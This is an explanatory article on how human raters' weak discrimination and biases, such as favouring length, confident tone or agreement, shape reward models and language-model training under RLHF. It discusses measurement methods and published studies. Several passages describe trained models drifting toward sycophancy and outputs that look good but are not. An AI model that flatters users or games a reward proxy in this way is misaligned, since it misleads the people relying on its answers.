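# Rater discrimination and rater bias in human feedback for training AI systems

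## How ratings train a model, and two ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply suits the person who asked. Someone who cannot define a clear explanation can usually pick the clearer of two. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and turn them into a training signal. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard form of the method, and divide RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a model of that feedback, and optimising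 the AI system against the fitted model.

The people who give the judgments are called raters, while people who rate the outputs of a product they are using, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up, are called users. The method depends on raters judging accurately. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that where they cannot, training may reward outputs that look good but are not. Ratings go wrong in two broad ways. The first is weak discrimination. Discrimination is how well a rater's judgments separate better outputs from worse ones, however lenient the rater is in general. The second is bias, which is when a rater consistently favours something other than quality. Both can produce the same number of mistakes, so a developer cannot tell them apart by counting mistakes alone.

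### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on ratings starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and then learned to respond to instructions by imitating example answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce these finer marks to a plain choice before training. He adds that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. The model can still learn from the choice when both answers are wrong.

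Raters cannot keep up with the number of outputs that training produces, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, according to the RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook on the subject. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

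P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one point 73%, and a gap of two points 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, the developer minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks two points the right way and 2.13 for one it ranks two points the wrong way, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs where the scores contradict the rater. The rater's choice is the only evidence of quality in this formula, so an answer chosen for its length counts exactly as much as one chosen for its accuracy.

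In the last step the developer trains the language model itself. At this stage the field calls it the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Training raises the average reward of the policy's answers and charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts and the harder training pushes towards high reward. Many papers write the formula the other way round, with β multiplying the penalty, so that a larger β means gentler training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, are among them. They also give the exact solution, which in the notation above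 is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, in other words, multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β at 1, an answer that scores one point above a rival gains a factor of about 2.7 over it, and with β at 3 a factor of about 20. The penalty matters because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of output and is unreliable elsewhere. Without it, Casper and colleagues report, language models often drift into nonsensical text.

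A developer can also get much of the effect without training the policy at all. Best-of-N draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward:

y = whichever of y₁, …, y_N has the largest r(x, y)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this procedure also shifts probability towards high-reward answers, and does so more as N grows. Rafailov and colleagues' own method drops the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the raters' choices. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it is subject to the same rater errors.

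RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. The RLHF Book places it between imitation of example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Many teams also use another AI model to make some of the comparisons. Human raters' errors therefore most directly affect outputs that no program can check, including much of what people ask chatbots for.

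### Random error, response bias and feature bias

Some rating errors are unrelated to the outputs, as when a rater misclicks or briefly loses concentration and marks the wrong box. The usual measure of this random error, or label noise, is a flip rate ε, the share of comparison labels that chance reverses. If careful raters would prefer answer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). As long as ε is below one half, the answer most careful raters would choose still gets most of the labels, and a larger dataset makes that majority easier to detect. If ε is one half, the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation.

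A single flip rate is a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement typically rises on complex or ambiguous prompts, so ε varies from one prompt to the next. Some disagreement is also not error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one person likes and another finds too wordy, where there may be no correct choice. The agreement rates that developers publish therefore call for caution. Casper and colleagues collect figures of 63% to 77% for agreement among raters, or between raters and researchers. Two raters can agree and both be wrong because they share a bad habit, so these figures don't measure accuracy, although they are sometimes read that way.

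Response bias is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the outputs. When raters approve or reject one output at a time, this bias takes the form of leniency or strictness, and two rates describe it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs a rater approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs the rater approves. Suppose one rater approves 60% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and a more lenient colleague approves 90% and 60%. The colleague's rates are both 30 points higher, but the gap between them is the same. When raters compare outputs, response bias is a habit of picking by position. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) includes a study of this habit in people, with 750 pairs of answers drawn from 25 instructions.

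Feature bias is a consistent preference for a property of the output other than quality. The most familiar example is length, and another is confident wording. Lambert adds formatting habits and what he calls prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer counts for too much. A rater who favours agreement with what the user already believes favours sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) connects this to egocentric bias, a known human tendency that may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own views.

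A feature bias found in a reward model may have come from the raters or from the reward model itself. Shah and colleagues point out that raters may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer, and that the reward model may then have learned to use length as a stand-in. In that case the bias comes from the reward model. But the raters could equally prefer long answers for their length, and the ratings alone are often not enough to tell which explanation is right. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which defines bias as systematic error, similarly notes that bias is difficult to estimate without reference answers from another source.

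A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) cleanly separates random noise from systematic bias. Each simulated output is a list of 20 numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. The simulated annotator compares two outputs by their true rewards plus random noise drawn anew for each pair. An automatic "teacher" also labels pairs, without noise but with the wrong weights, which are the true weights plus a fixed shift in one direction. The experimenter controls the size of the shift. The annotator's mistakes have no consistent direction, while the teacher's all come from the same shift. Having the teacher label more pairs therefore measures the shift more precisely but doesn't correct it.

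In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions may shift what human raters prefer. If these shifts are independent from rater to rater and centred on a stable preference, they act as extra label noise, which averaging reduces. If they mostly run in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them and the reward model learns them, even when each rater works alone. The paper proposes a way to test the hypothesis but doesn't provide evidence that stress shifts raters' preferences in this way. The statistical point applies to a shared bias from any cause.

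### What a comparison cancels

Having raters compare outputs with each other almost completely removes the bias that comes from some raters being stricter than others. Suppose a strict rater would give two answers 4 and 6 out of 10, and a lenient rater would give them 7 and 9. Both would choose the second answer if asked which is better. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding three points to each doesn't change its result.

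Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions give the same predicted preferences and the same trained policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. In the solution above, adding such an amount multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. A rater can therefore be generous about poems and harsh about tax advice without doing harm, as long as the rater is equally generous or harsh toward every answer to the same prompt.

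This protection fails when a rater is so lenient that every answer gets full marks. Such a rater has stopped discriminating between answers, and a comparison cannot recover a difference the rater does not register. Leniency can also do damage when a company trains on separate approvals from users instead of comparisons. If the company happens to show chattier answers to its most enthusiastic customers, their general good will earns those answers more approval, and training then rewards chattiness.

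Position habits are nearly as easy to neutralise. A rater might pick the first answer without reading in 20% of pairs and judge the rest properly. If the software shuffles the order, half of those blind picks match the answer a careful rater would choose and half don't, so the labels look exactly as they would with a flip rate of 0.10. Shuffling turns the response bias into random error, which loses some information but doesn't favour either model. Without shuffling, if a new model's answers always came first, the same habit would look like a preference for the new model.

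Feature bias does not cancel. Write the rater's private score for an answer as its quality, plus a weight w times its length, plus a constant c for leniency. The difference between two answers is then

[quality of A − quality of B] + w × [length of A − length of B]

The constant c has dropped out, but the length term remains unless the two answers are equally long. A test set of equally long answers would therefore never reveal it.

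Comparing answers directly may even make bias worse. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as raters. They recorded which answer in each pair the model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the model judge again. When the models compared the two answers directly, the rewritten one won in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately on a seven-point scale, it outscored the other answer in about 9%. The results were similar for all three kinds of rewriting.

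Another result from the same work suggests a reason. Given two answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though ties were allowed. If a judge avoids ties, it has to choose between equally good answers on some other basis, which can be an irrelevant feature. The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people react to such rewriting as strongly as these models did.

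Going back to separate scores would not clearly solve the problem. Casper and colleagues say that people's numerical ratings are poorly calibrated, less consistent between raters and harder to give. Comparisons have another drawback besides feature bias, because they do not record how much better the better answer is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values one kind of action at 1. The evaluator values a second kind at 10 when they recognise it, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. Comparisons favour the first kind in 60% of cases, even though the second has an average value of 4.

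### Two raters with the same accuracy

Two raters can have the same overall accuracy but make different errors, as this invented example shows. Each rater judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, and each pair has one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in the other 50. Rater R picks the right answer 70% of the time, whichever is longer. Rater L picks it 95% of the time when it is longer and 45% when it is shorter. The table gives the expected number of pairs in each case.

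| Expected number of pairs | Rater R | Rater L |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer chosen, where it is longer (of 50) | 35 | 47.5 |
| Right answer chosen, where it is shorter (of 50) | 35 | 22.5 |
| Right answer chosen, all pairs (of 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Longer answer chosen, all pairs (of 100) | 50 | 75 |

Both raters score 70% against an answer key. R behaves like a perfect rater whose judgments are flipped with probability 0.30. R's 30 mistakes are split evenly between favouring the longer answer and favouring the shorter one, while 27.5 of L's 30 mistakes favour the longer answer. When the shorter answer is correct, L chooses it less than half the time.

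L has some real discrimination, but also a feature bias toward length. A rater who looked only at length would score 100% on the half of the pairs where the right answer is longer and zero on the other half, whereas L scores 45% on that harder half. Because of the bias, L's overall score depends on how many pairs in the test set have a longer right answer. If 80 of the 100 pairs had, L would have scored 85% and R still 70%, and a manager choosing between them would have kept L.

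The difference grows when a developer pools several raters' opinions. If five raters like R judge each pair independently and the majority decides, accuracy rises from 70% to about 84%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. Five raters like L reach almost 100% where the right answer is longer but fall to about 41% where it is shorter, which leaves their overall accuracy at 70%. With more raters like L, accuracy approaches 50% because the majority becomes certain to choose the longer answer. A real panel would mix people with different biases, some of which would offset each other. But Casper and colleagues warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and many people in one workforce could share a preference for longer answers.

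Raters with equal accuracy scores may still produce different trained behaviour, because the reward model is trained on their individual choices. L's choices have a pattern that R's lack, and a reward model fitted to L's choices will give length a positive weight. Harder optimisation may then turn that weight into a larger change in the policy.

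## Measuring how well raters judge and which way they lean

Raters who approve or reject one output at a time can also have the same accuracy but different faults, as raters R and L did. Suppose one rater approves 80% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, while another approves 50% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. On a test set that is half good and half bad, both are right 65% of the time, but the first errs mostly by approving bad outputs and the second mostly by rejecting good ones.

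Psychologists have had standard measures for telling such raters apart since the 1950s. These measures need an answer key, a record of which outputs are really good. Much of what developers ask raters to judge has no answer key, so in those cases researchers rely on weaker evidence, mainly whether raters agree with each other and with themselves.

### Measures that need an answer key

An answer key gives the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) directly. The simplest summary is Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, which is 0.3 for both raters. A perfect rater has a J of 1. A rater who approves good and bad outputs equally often has a J of 0, however generous they are, and a negative J means the rater approves bad outputs more often than good ones.

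Signal detection theory adds an account of how the rater decides. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it back to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on how people judge weights. Each output gives the rater an impression of quality. Good outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for good and bad outputs overlap. The rater approves whatever makes an impression above some cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them:

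d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Both raters therefore have a d-prime of 0.84. Their criteria are opposite: −0.42 for the first, who is lenient, and +0.42 for the second, who is strict. (Wixted also treats a lenient criterion as negative, although his printed formula leaves out the minus sign.)

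The last two rows of the table are the raters from the earlier discussion of leniency.

| TPR | FPR | J | d-prime | Criterion | Accuracy, half of outputs good | Accuracy, 80% of outputs good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.84 | +0.42 | 65% | 56% |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.78 | +0.14 | 65% | 62% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.3 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% | 80% |

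The last column shows why accuracy is a poor way to compare raters who have seen different material. When most outputs are good, lenient raters score well because they approve most outputs. If every output were good, a rater who approved everything would score 100%.

J and d-prime can also rank raters differently. All four raters have the same J, but the most lenient has the highest d-prime, because the same gap in approval rates reflects a larger difference in impressions when the rates are near 0% or 100%. In Wixted's example, two people each have a d-prime of 2.0, but one scores 84% and the other 74%, only because the second says yes more readily. Their J values would be 0.68 and 0.48.

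Neither measure is right in every case. The formula for d-prime assumes two bell curves of equal width. If that is wrong, a rater's d-prime may change when they become stricter, even though they can tell good from bad as well as before. Wixted argues that J also makes a hidden assumption, usually that the evidence is all or nothing. Researchers who collect confidence ratings can plot TPR against FPR at every cut-off and use the area under the curve, which depends on neither assumption. J is still useful to a developer who trains on approvals, because it is the actual gap in approval rate between good and bad outputs.

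In a direct comparison, the rater picks the output that makes the better impression and has no cut-off to set, so percent correct is a reasonable measure of discrimination. Under the theory's assumptions, a rater with a d-prime of 0.84 would pick the good output over the bad one about 72% of the time.

In a small test, a rater may approve every good output. This gives a TPR of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to subtract half an approval, so 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98. Similarly, if a rater approves none of 25 bad outputs, adding half an approval gives an FPR of 0.02.

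The criterion measures response bias, but it can miss a feature bias. A rater might approve 60% of good and 30% of bad outputs when they are short, and 90% and 60% when they are long. If half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones are long, the combined rates are 75% and 45%, which look like mild leniency, even though the rater is slightly strict with short outputs and very lenient with long ones. If 80% of the bad outputs but only 20% of the good ones were long, the combined rates would be 66% and 54%, and J would fall to 0.12. The rater would look almost unable to judge, although J within each length would still be 0.3. To measure a feature bias, a tester has to record the feature and calculate the rates separately for outputs with and without it.

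### Agreement, and why a shared bias raises it

Without an answer key, the usual check is to have two people judge the same item and count how often they agree. Some agreement is luck. Two raters who approve 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

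Kappa is 0 for the two random raters and 1 for perfect agreement. For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7 against a 1 counts 36 times as much as a 7 against a 6. When raters compare two answers in shuffled order, chance agreement is about 50%, so the agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues collected correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.26 to 0.54.

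Agreement is a guide to accuracy only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If they are, two raters who are each right with probability a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 63% would mean each is right about 75% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. Raters with the same bias don't make independent mistakes. The table pairs R, whose errors are random, with a second rater of the same kind, and does the same for L, who favours longer answers.

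| | Two raters like R | Two raters like L |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement, where the right answer is longer | 58% | 90.5% |
| Agreement, where the right answer is shorter | 58% | 50.5% |
| Agreement, all pairs | 58% | 70.5% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy that the formula would suggest | 70% | 82% |

The biased pair of raters scores higher on every measure of agreement but is no more accurate. In an extreme case, two raters who always choose the longer answer would agree on every pair of answers and have a kappa of 1, but be right only half the time. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because it removes only the agreement that comes from each rater's general habit of answering "A" or "B", and in shuffled pairs the longer answer is as likely to be A as B.

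The same problem comes up when developers test a reward model on choices they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those choices come from the same group of raters, the test cannot expose a bias the group shares. A reward model that had learned to favour length from raters like L would score higher on the test because of that bias.

### What the published figures show

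Most published agreement figures come from datasets that are several years old, so they are best read as a historical record of particular workforces judging the output of models much weaker than today's. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

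One of the earliest sets of ratings comes from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) measured agreement on 371 summaries that at least two raters had scored. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage of the important content, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. The two raters gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave mostly 7s, so they would often have matched by chance, which kappa corrects for.

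*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts agreement between researchers and raters at 63% for HH-RLHF, the dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chatbot conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Wu also had 50 new participants judge pairs from the same dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.12 against a chance level of 50%.

The drop from 63% to 56.1% is hard to interpret because Wu used a selection of 300 pairs with fairly short responses, while the earlier researchers judged other pairs. Agreement this low could come from careless participants, mistakes in the 2022 labels or pairs whose responses are about equally good. Such pairs are probably part of the cause. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo mark every HH-RLHF response as helpful or not and harmless or not. The model found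 no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs. The researchers also read the data themselves and confirmed that the responses were often indistinguishable.

### Whether one rater's judgment is stable

Wu mainly wanted to know whether raters notice when someone switches their answer. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and detected only 13% of the secret swaps of the photograph they had chosen.

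Wu repeated this with chatbot responses. Wu recruited 50 participants through the online platform Prolific, and each chose the better response in 20 pairs. After half of these choices, Wu showed the participant one response by itself on a new page, labeled it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. Four times per participant, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and didn't detect the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants didn't detect any.

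The written explanations are more informative than the headline figure. In 42 of the 200 cases, participants gave reasons that fitted only the swapped-in response. For example, one participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which said Lucifer is itself a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. In 69 cases, the reasons fitted the participant's original choice, which was no longer on the screen. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response.

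The study gives good reason to distrust raters' explanations of their own choices. It also suggests that many choices are weakly held, since people let them be reversed without complaint. It doesn't show that raters would choose differently if they judged the same pair again, because Wu never asked them to and lists repeat testing as future work. The 69 explanations that matched the first choice suggest that many people still remembered what they had preferred, and some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants.

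The study measures accuracy even less directly, because it has no answer key. A rater could miss all four swaps and still have chosen the better response every time. Ordinary annotation software records the rater's choice and doesn't switch it afterwards, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would probably make a swap easier to spot.

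A direct test of stability is to give a rater the same item twice. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. When the same person had rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of cases. In 44 of these cases the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the average gap was 35 points. One person gave the same short reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

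Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether wording affects ratings, using PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. A rater's two scores for a pair were less than 15 points apart in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These raters had passed attention checks, so carelessness does not fully explain the differences. However, the test used only three pairs, and the researchers themselves decided which requests were equivalent.

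In PluriHarms, raters with above-average inconsistency also rated content about 13 points less harmful than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just symmetric noise that averaging removes. The scale may account for part of this result, since someone who rates most requests near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the result holds up, a developer who discards inconsistent raters also changes the average rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues discarded them, the majority judgment of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

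### Models that estimate a rater's severity

When several people score overlapping sets of outputs, a statistical model can estimate each rater's habits together with the quality of each output. Educational testing researchers developed such item response models for exams, and use versions of them to adjust for harsh and lenient essay markers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to the OpenAI summary ratings. Its formula is

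log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives a summary the score k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, δ is how hard it is to score well on the dimension being rated, such as coherence, and ρ is the rater's severity. The last term, τ_k, is the rater's own threshold for moving up to score k. If one rater would give the higher of two adjacent scores half the time, a rater who is one unit more severe would give it 27% of the time.

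An analyst can also use the thresholds to measure centrality, a reluctance to leave the middle of the scale. A rater with this habit readily gives middle scores and rarely gives extreme ones, so the thresholds lie far apart and have a high standard deviation. The estimates depend on raters scoring some of the same summaries. If one group scores only summaries that no one else scores, an analyst cannot tell whether the raters are harsh or the summaries are bad.

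Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also strongly favoured the middle of the scale. On raw averages, T5, a conventionally trained model, was the best system. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that unusually severe raters had scored one of these two models.

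They call the analysis a proof of concept, and there are two reasons to be careful with the new ranking. They fitted the model separately for each summariser because they could not estimate a joint version that included the summariser as a term. A rater's severity is therefore relative to the other raters of the same summariser, and the adjusted averages may not share a common scale. They also had no independent measure of quality to check whether the new order was better than the old one.

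The model can only measure how raters differ from each other. If all 15 had favoured long summaries, longer summaries would have received a higher θ, as if length were part of quality. Comparisons already cancel most differences in severity, so models of this kind are most useful when raters give separate scores, as they often do when developers evaluate a finished system.

### Reading biases off a reward model

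A bias that all raters share may still show up in the reward model that a developer trains on their choices. Revel and colleagues measure it with what they call a feature imprint. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were qualities that the dataset's makers wanted to encourage, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the reward model's scores to the labels:

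r(x, y) = α_x + sum over features f of β_f × [1 if y has feature f, otherwise 0] + error

Each prompt x has its own constant α_x, so the calculation compares responses to the same prompt. The imprint β_f is the number of extra points associated with feature f when the other labelled features are equal.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, an earlier one that had not trained on HH-RLHF and a later one that had. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Since the earlier version rewarded eloquence more, the bias toward eloquence cannot have started with the HH-RLHF raters, although they may have helped to preserve it.

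A positive imprint doesn't prove bias, because eloquent responses may also be better in ways that none of the 19 labels capture, in which case the reward model is right to score them higher. A cleaner test changes the style and keeps the meaning, as Tripathi and colleagues did with AI judges. Revel and colleagues had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs and looked at those where the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only positive tone had a clear effect. When the response people had preferred became less positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the other response rose by 13%.

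The labeller's faults also affect the method's results. Revel and colleagues found that different language models disagreed about some of the labels. If GPT-4 Turbo tends to call long responses helpful, for example, part of a length bias would show up as an imprint of helpfulness.

### Stress as a possible shared bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize a "rater state bias": long exposure to distressing material would make raters prefer replies that offer comfort at once, validate the user without conditions and put off giving advice. They have no data from raters.

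If a share f of all judgments comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring such a reply by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ. With 20% of judgments affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by 3 points. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, whose labels would give about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. All of these values are illustrative, and they note that no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

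Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, but only one is directly about raters: the more distressing content raters have seen, the more they should prefer validating replies. Testing this requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold. The other four are about trained models, including one that the pattern should be stronger when users write about loss or loneliness than when they ask factual questions. A company could produce the same pattern by deliberately making its chatbot warm towards unhappy users, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that evidence from models alone could not show that the raters' state caused it.

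The reasons to take this hypothesis seriously come mostly from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable within a session and from month to month, after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the model they were judging.

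### When disagreement is not a mistake

All of the measures that use an answer key assume that one answer is better for everyone, which is often false. One PRISM prompt is a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, and the chatbot gave a neutral reply. One rater may reasonably find that reply balanced, and another may reasonably find it evasive. TPR, FPR and accuracy have no meaning here, because no fact would make either rater wrong. Such cases may be common. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who found diverging preferences in more than 30% of examples and attributed them more to systematic causes than to random noise.

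Asking raters the same question again is the main way to tell a real difference of opinion from an error. If two raters disagree and each gives the same answer a month later, they probably hold different views. If their answers change each time, they may have no view to measure. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes.

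Ghafouri and colleagues turn this into a procedure for sorting ratings. If a rater's scores for the same item vary widely and the content gives little basis for a preference, they treat the scores as non-attitudes and would discard them or give them less weight. If the scores change with the question's wording, the rater is probably forming a preference on the spot, and the developer should improve the question. Illogical answers on clear-cut items suggest a fault in the task or a lack of attention. They count a score as a genuine preference only if it passes all of these checks.

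They classified the 44 inconsistent PRISM repeats in this way and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 preferences formed on the spot, 4 task failures and 1 genuine but unsettled opinion. They counted the rater who gave the Kanye reply 87 one time and 54 another as forming a preference on the spot. Because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, these shares don't describe ratings in general. The classification also involves judgment, since a rater who changes their score for a greeting could be bored rather than lack a view.

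Consistency checks miss raters who consistently apply different standards. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their answers reliably, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though it comes from reading the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters, or testing whether particular items work differently for different groups. Consistency checks also miss feature bias, because someone who always prefers the longer answer will pass every test of stability.

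A second opinion from outside the group of raters can help, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied ranked the rejected response above the one people had chosen in 26% of HH-RLHF pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training on the dataset, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. The human labels in that second group may be mistakes that both models detected, or the two models may share a preference that people don't have.

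Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by having raters score different qualities separately. OpenAI's summary raters scored factual accuracy separately from coherence, and their instructions allowed an accuracy score of at most 5 out of 7 for a summary that added anything the article didn't mention. Anyone with the article could therefore confirm that a rater was wrong to give a summary with an invented detail a 7 for accuracy. But if two raters gave the same summary a 5 and a 6 for coherence, neither score broke the instructions.

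## How weak discrimination changes what training selects

Random rating mistakes make the ratings of good and bad outputs more alike, so training has a smaller difference to act on. They do not push training towards any particular kind of bad output. The size of the difference depends on the flip rate for comparisons and on Youden's index, J, for approvals. If a rater's J is negative, training favours bad outputs over good ones.

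### Random flips in comparisons

If careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, a flip rate of ε changes the share of labels that favour A to

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

This rearranges the earlier formula for label noise. The true preference's distance from an even split is p − ½, and label noise multiplies that distance by 1 − 2ε. With ε at 0.1, every preference moves a fifth of the way towards 50%. With ε at 0.3, the flip rate that matched rater R, it moves three-fifths of the way. The stronger of two preferences remains stronger as long as ε is below one half, and the order reverses when ε is above it.

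The table adds the reward gap for each preference, meaning the difference in Bradley–Terry scores that would produce it.

| True preference for A (reward gap) | Labels for A, ε = 0.1 (reward gap) | Labels for A, ε = 0.3 (reward gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 58% (0.32) | 54% (0.16) |
| 80% (1.39) | 74% (1.05) | 62% (0.49) |
| 99% (4.60) | 89% (2.11) | 70% (0.83) |

Random labeling errors shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.1, the gap for a 60% preference loses about a fifth of its size, while the gap for a 99% preference loses more than half. Even a terrible answer still wins at least 10% of the labels because of these errors, so its reward cannot fall more than 2.2 points below its rival's. The rewards therefore understate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

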